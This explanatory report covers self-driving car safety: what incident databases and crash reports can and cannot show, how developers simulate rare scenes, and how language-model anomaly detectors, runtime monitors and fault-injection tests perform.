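*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports, with the driverless-testing miles that companies report to California's DMV. From December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data, the monthly number of incidents was almost flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month.

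The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 27 per cent of the time. The study nevertheless attributes the number of incidents to growth in driving rather than worsening safety. That may be right, but these data cannot distinguish a falling rate from a steady one. The data also end before Waymo's school bus, flooding and freeway cases.

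News reports were a poor substitute for official records. The monthly number of incidents in the database had a correlation of 0.12 with the number of collisions reported to the DMV, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Journalists are more likely to cover a car in wet concrete than a dented bumper, so a list of famous failures helps identify types of failure but is a poor measure of how often they happen.

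### Why known incidents cannot rank the companies

NHTSA's reporting order does not require companies to disclose their mileage. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

| Company | Crash reports | Driverless mileage |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Files with NHTSA and publishes a list of the crashes behind its statistics | Publishes it by city |
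| Tesla | Files with NHTSA | Does not publish enough to calculate a comparable rate |
| Zoox | Files with NHTSA | Does not publish enough to calculate a comparable rate |
| Baidu, in China | Outside NHTSA's reporting order | Has given a fleet total of more than 100 million kilometres |

From 2021 to 2024, IIHS counted 89 police-reportable crashes involving Waymo's cars, 50 involving Cruise's and 10 involving Zoox's, with or without a safety driver (IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). These counts don't show whose cars crashed most often, because they don't account for miles driven. At Waymo's driverless rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, a company would have 10 crashes in about 8 million miles. Zoox's cars crashed more often than Waymo's if they drove less than that, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they did.

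Recalls and investigations are no better for ranking companies. Zoox has also recalled its software, including in May 2025 after a collision in Las Vegas, but a recall may reflect a company's willingness to report a fault as much as the fault itself. The Los Angeles Times reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, far too soon to estimate a crash rate. Baidu's claim of no "liability accident" depends on who was at fault, while Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault.

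The chance of discovering a failure also varies from place to place, as the cameras on Austin's school buses showed.

Even the federal crash reports can mislead people comparing companies. For a driverless car, Waymo enters "none" as the driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that searching the 2021 to 2024 data for "none" returns 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Anyone who took these to be all the driverless crashes would conclude that Cruise had no such crashes, although its car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco during those years.

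## How developers prepare for situations their cars have not met

A fleet's crash record is a poor guide to how its cars will handle something they have never encountered, so developers try to create rare situations before the cars meet them on the road. They search driving logs for odd events, simulate others, and add software meant to detect unusual scenes. Most of the published evidence for these methods comes from simulators and image collections, and very little of it shows whether improvements carry over to public roads.

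### From an incident to a new release

Waymo uses an AI system called the Critic to review its cars' driving and flag poor behaviour. In a hypothetical case, the Critic might flag a robotaxi that drove between two cones into a closed freeway lane at night. Waymo then generates better responses to the flagged events, trains the driving software on them, tests the updated software in simulation, and releases it once a safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

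The engineers first search the fleet's logs for similar events, because they cannot tell from a single case whether the darkness, the cone spacing or something else caused the mistake. They need records of cars that crossed a line of cones, cars that braked late near one, and cars that handled the same closure well. AI models can do some of this sorting. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, had one model write an explanation of each recorded failure and another group the explanations into recurring types. An AI judge found that 76 per cent of the explanations agreed with those of human experts on 100 simulated videos of kitchen robots, but only 57 per cent did on 30 videos of real robots. The researchers also sorted dashcam videos of car crashes, but had no large set of expert explanations to check the results against. Engineers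 who relied on such explanations without checking them could fix the wrong fault.

Next, the engineers recreate the incident in simulation and run the old software in it. If the simulated car doesn't enter the closed lane as the real one did, the recreation lacks something that mattered, and a fix that passes there proves little. The simulation also has to be closed-loop, which means that other traffic reacts to what the car does. In an open-loop simulation, traffic repeats its recorded movements regardless, so a lorry behind would drive straight through a car that braked.

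The engineers then vary the scene. Four cone spacings, three kinds of lighting and three flagger conditions (no flagger, one who signals drivers to stay out, and one who waves them into the coned-off lane) make 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 versions. Adding five traffic levels, five speeds and four road curves makes 3,600. The flagger matters most, because the car should enter the lane in the 12 of the 36 versions where the flagger waves it in. The invented results below show why the engineers have to test for both entering the lane when the car should stay out and staying out when it should enter.

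| Software | Enters when it should stay out (24 versions) | Stays out when a flagger waves it in (12 versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Old release | 10 | 3 |
| First fix, which treats cones as a wall | 1 | 11 |
| Second fix, which also reads the flagger's signal | 2 | 2 |

If the engineers keep adjusting the software until it passes all 36 versions, it may handle only those 36. A fairer test would hold back some versions, such as all those with cones 30 metres apart, until the software is finished. Uber's replay of the Tempe crash had no held-back tests.

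Developers also have to repeat tests unrelated to cones, because changing one part of the software can expose a fault in another, as Waymo's August 2025 release did around school buses. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before deploying safety-relevant updates.

Finally, the developer installs the release on a few cars before the rest. Suppose the fleet drives 4 million miles a week and 5 per cent of the cars get the new software first. Those cars drive 200,000 miles that week. If the release has a new fault that shows up once in 100,000 miles, the developer has an 86 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in that time. If the fault shows up once in 10 million miles, the chance is 2 per cent. A staged release therefore catches common faults but misses most rare ones.

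A further weakness of Waymo's version of the loop is that its driving software, simulator and Critic all derive from the same large AI model. Waymo warns that without a good Critic the driving software risks "grading its own homework", but a shared origin could give all three the same blind spot. If the underlying model gives too little weight to widely spaced cones, the car may drive past them, the simulator may rarely generate them, and the Critic may not flag the error. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and the public, which helps because it comes from outside the model.

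### Generated worlds and collections of rare scenes

Logs contain only what the fleet has already met, so Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates artificial camera and lidar data for scenes that its cars may never have recorded. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction, move other road users, or send the car down a route it didn't take. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

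Waymo's examples of generated scenes include an elephant, a tornado, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Waymo published them in February 2026, about two months before one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. The announcement shows that Waymo could generate a flood scene, but it gives no results for how the driving software performed in one, or for how well performance in generated scenes predicts performance on the road. Lidar is a particular concern because videos of floods contain no lidar readings. The generated readings for deep water are probably only as good as the real ones Waymo had for training.

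Other researchers have tested whether generated scenes can teach software to detect a rare object. *M4World* (2026) describes a simulator that learned from a few real clips of a truck hauling trees and then generated 500 artificial ones. This type of load apparently confused a Waymo in Phoenix in 2024. A detector trained on 50,000 real clips found only 1.0 per cent of such trucks. With the 500 artificial clips added, it found 69.7 per cent, and its performance on ordinary objects stayed about the same. But somebody had to know that tree-hauling trucks were a problem before generating the clips, so the method does not find unknown problems.

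In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo (2025) searched real driving for rare scenes. They ran automatic filters over 6,391,012 miles of logs to find things like road closures, uniformed people directing traffic, animals and flooded roads. The filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers accepted about 30 per cent of those, or roughly one mile in every 3,000 driven. At that rate, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would cover more than 1,000 such miles a week. The public dataset contains 4,021 segments of this kind.

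To score a driving model on these scenes, people rate three possible paths for the next five seconds on a scale from 0 to 10. The model proposes its own path and gets the rating of the one it matches, with a deduction if the match is loose. Training on the dataset raised one model's score from 7.14 to 7.22, and the best published entry reached 7.99. The minimum score is 4, even for a model that turns right where every rated path turns left, so a model could earn a respectable average despite some dangerous choices. The test is also open-loop, which means the model's path doesn't affect what happens next in the scene.

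*Dash2Sim* turns dashcam videos of road works into closed-loop tests, in which the simulated car's actions affect what happens next. Ghosh and colleagues reconstructed 4,244 scenes. The human drivers had all got through without an incident, so their paths should score well in an accurate reconstruction. To discard bad reconstructions without inspecting each one, the researchers replayed each driver's path in the simulator and kept the 2,201 scenes in which it scored above 90 out of 100. Removing all other traffic raised the best planner's score only from 57.5 to 62.2, so the temporary layout was the main difficulty.

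The videos show daytime driving in good weather, and the simulated drivers do not respond to flaggers. *Dash2Sim* could therefore vary the cones in the invented example but not properly test the lighting or the flagger. Results can also differ greatly between simulators. In *OpenLongTail* (2026), which trained driving models on real and generated rare scenes, two versions had no collisions in simulated work zones but collided in 12.5 per cent of runs at complex junctions, which could mean a single crash in only eight runs.

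| Work | What a good result means | Link to driving on public roads |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo World Model | The ADS behaves well in generated scenes | Waymo's announcement gives no comparison |
| *M4World* | A detector finds a rare kind of truck | Tests detection, not driving |
| *WOD-E2E* | A proposed path resembles one that people rated highly | Real scenes, but no car follows the path |
| *Dash2Sim* | A planner gets through reconstructed road works | "Remains an open problem", according to its authors |

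Waymo's freeway update of June 2026 did not keep its cars out of closed lanes that autumn. The update is the closest thing to a road test of the whole preparation process. Waymo has not published its simulation results, so nobody outside the company knows whether the simulations failed to reveal the remaining fault or Waymo never tested for it.

### Asking a language model whether a scene is odd

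A large language model learns from huge amounts of text, and a vision-language model learns from pictures as well. Such models may have useful knowledge about things that rarely appear in driving datasets, just as a person can learn what a flagger does by reading about road works. The slower part of Waymo's driving software is a vision-language model, which provides hints about scenes such as a police officer directing traffic around a crash. Waymo considers these models too slow to control the car in real time and too weak at judging where things are.

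In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on 12 real scenes that had reportedly confused self-driving cars. The scenes included a truck carrying unlit traffic lights, a car with cyclists printed on its back, and an officer directing traffic by hand. An object detector turned each picture into a short written description. Each model then used the description to classify the scene as normal or anomalous, with a confidence level.

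The published table has every model labelling every scene an anomaly, but often with little confidence.

| Language model | Scenes with at least 50% confidence | Confidence for the traffic officer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 of 12 | 10% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10 of 12 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 9 of 12 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 of 12 | 5% |

These results are weaker than they look. The detector searches a picture for things that match a list of phrases, and the researchers had put descriptions of the anomalies on the list, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". A car on the road would not have those descriptions in advance. The study also included no ordinary scenes, so it could not measure false alarms, and a program that called everything an anomaly would have scored 12 out of 12. Even without these problems, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a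 true miss rate of up to 22 per cent. Loukas and colleagues did not report how long the models took to answer.

A larger study, *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), did measure the delay. Its planner is built around a small vision-language model, and a separate component first judges whether a scene is simple or complex. In a simple scene, the model immediately chooses an action, such as "keep lane and slow down". In a complex scene, it first writes down the conditions, the important objects and the available lanes.

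Fixed rules then check whether the action fits what the model wrote. For instance, if the model has noted an obstacle directly ahead, it must slow down or stop. The consistency score is the share of complex scenes in which the answer breaks none of these rules. It measures whether the model acts on its own description, not whether that description is correct, so a model that describes a closed lane as open and then moves into it can pass.

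| Measure | Main test set (574 scenes) | Average of six external sets (96 to 108 scenes each) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers consistent with the rules | 97.20% | 85.18% |
| Correct action | 80.14% | 65.47% |
| Complex scenes wrongly treated as simple | 6.65% | 25.10% |

The main test scenes came from the same driving dataset as the training scenes. The external scenes came from other sources and covered night driving, rain and snow, construction zones, complex junctions, dense city traffic and traffic signs. In the construction set, the planner chose the correct action 66.84 per cent of the time. That set has only about 100 scenes, so the figure is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, but the overall decline is too large and regular to be chance. The last row is the most worrying because the planner skipped its careful reasoning in a quarter of the scenes that needed it.

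On a chip made for data centres, the planner took 430 milliseconds on average, and 520 when it reasoned about every scene. A car at 65 mph covers 15 metres in 520 milliseconds. That delay is acceptable for advice about a closure 300 metres ahead, but too long for reacting to a worker who steps out from behind a truck.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that too much reasoning can cause needless caution, though they did not report a simple false-alarm rate. Accuracy fell to 77.87 per cent when the model reasoned about every scene, and in one example it wrongly identified a hazard on a clear road and chose an unnecessarily cautious action. The researchers tested only single decisions and did not have the planner drive, even in simulation.

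### Runtime monitors and deliberate errors

A runtime monitor is software that checks the automated driving system while it drives and raises an alarm when it detects a possible problem. Waymo's onboard check of every planned path is one kind, but it depends on the car perceiving the street accurately. If the car misses the cones that close a lane, the check may treat a path into that lane as legal.

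Another kind of monitor detects unfamiliar scenes. Loukas and colleagues describe an earlier two-stage design in which a fast program compares the current scene with stored ones. If none is similar, a slower language model assesses whether the difference is dangerous and what the car should do, such as slow down, request remote assistance or seek a minimal risk condition. Responding correctly matters as much as detecting the danger. The Waymo in San Antonio, for example, had detected the floodwater but kept going.

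False alarms limit how sensitive such a monitor can be. *WOD-E2E* gives a figure of one unusual mile in 3,000. At that rate, if a monitor flagged 95 per cent of unusual miles and 1 per cent of ordinary ones, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would get about 1,270 useful alarms and 40,000 false ones. Seventy remote assistants could probably handle these alarms, which would average four a minute, but the cars would slow down or stop for no reason 40,000 times a week. In a storm or a blackout, many of the alarms would arrive at once.

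Developers can also test what happens when the car's picture of the street is wrong. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) inserted errors between the software that detects objects and the software that controls the car. They therefore did not have to work out which sensor fault or model error might produce each one. They ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with inserted errors.

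In simulations, five kinds of error significantly raised the odds of a collision: missing an object, losing sight of a whole region, placing objects at the wrong angle, detecting objects that did not exist, and receiving information late. A sixth, which shifted objects in a straight line, brought cars closer together without significantly increasing collisions. These results may not apply elsewhere, because every simulation used the same type of junction. For example, a one-metre shift could matter much more beside a line of cones.

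In the invented example of the closed lane, engineers could delete every second cone from the car's picture of the road and check whether the car still stays out of the lane. If the car enters the lane, the design depends too heavily on perfect detection, and the engineers have found this out before the sensors miss half the cones one night on a real road.

### Will more data cover the long tail?

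Waymo argues for training a few large models on vast amounts of driving. It says such models learn for themselves what matters in a scene, whereas many small programs built on engineers' assumptions become brittle and hard to maintain. Its best evidence is its low rate of injury crashes over hundreds of millions of miles. *M4World* gives evidence that a few hundred well-chosen examples can fix a severe weakness. In *Dash2Sim*, training a planner on road works from even one city improved its performance across all 17 cities, so at least some of what it learned carried over to places it had not seen.

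Koopman doubts that a large number of past miles can settle the matter, because the software keeps changing. He also asks what other critical hazards Waymo and its competitors may have missed that will appear as they expand to more cities. On this view, developers should expect surprises, and a car needs to recognise when it cannot handle a situation. The drop in the planning study's scores supports him, as does another result from *Dash2Sim*. After training on road works from all 17 cities, the planner only matched another that had scored 24 out of 100. The best planner, which has a rule-based safety mechanism, scored more than twice as high without that training.

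Part of the disagreement is about the shape of the long tail, which a simple calculation can illustrate with two sets of rare situations. A car encounters a situation from each set once every 10,000 miles, and the developer permanently fixes the car's handling of each kind of situation after one encounter.

| What the long tail contains | Surprises that are still new after 200 million miles | After 1 billion miles |
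|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of situation, each met once in 1 million miles | Almost none | Almost none |
| 100,000 kinds, each met once in 1 billion miles | 82% | 37% |

A fleet of Waymo's size has already met nearly every situation if the real long tail resembles the first row, but it will keep meeting new ones for years if the tail resembles the second. Nobody has measured which row is closer. The calculation overstates the difficulty in one way, because software that has learned to avoid a sofa on the road may also avoid a mattress. It also leaves out a difficulty, since developers do not always fix a problem the first time. More examples of closed freeway lanes would have helped Waymo only if the software had learned the right response from them.

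The two sides differ less in practice than in their arguments. Waymo supplements its large model with the path check and remote assistance. It also says there is no substitute for driverless miles, because they reveal situations that human drivers or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". If that is right, some unexpected situations will occur on public roads before developers simulate them, as Koopman argues.

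A car that misjudges a situation with high confidence will not request help, so Koopman also suggests a safeguard that does not depend on the car. States could give driverless fleets something like the penalty points human drivers get. After repeated dangerous violations, the company would have to stop operating or keep its cars out of the situations they were handling badly. The rule would take effect only after several failures, but nobody would need to have predicted them.
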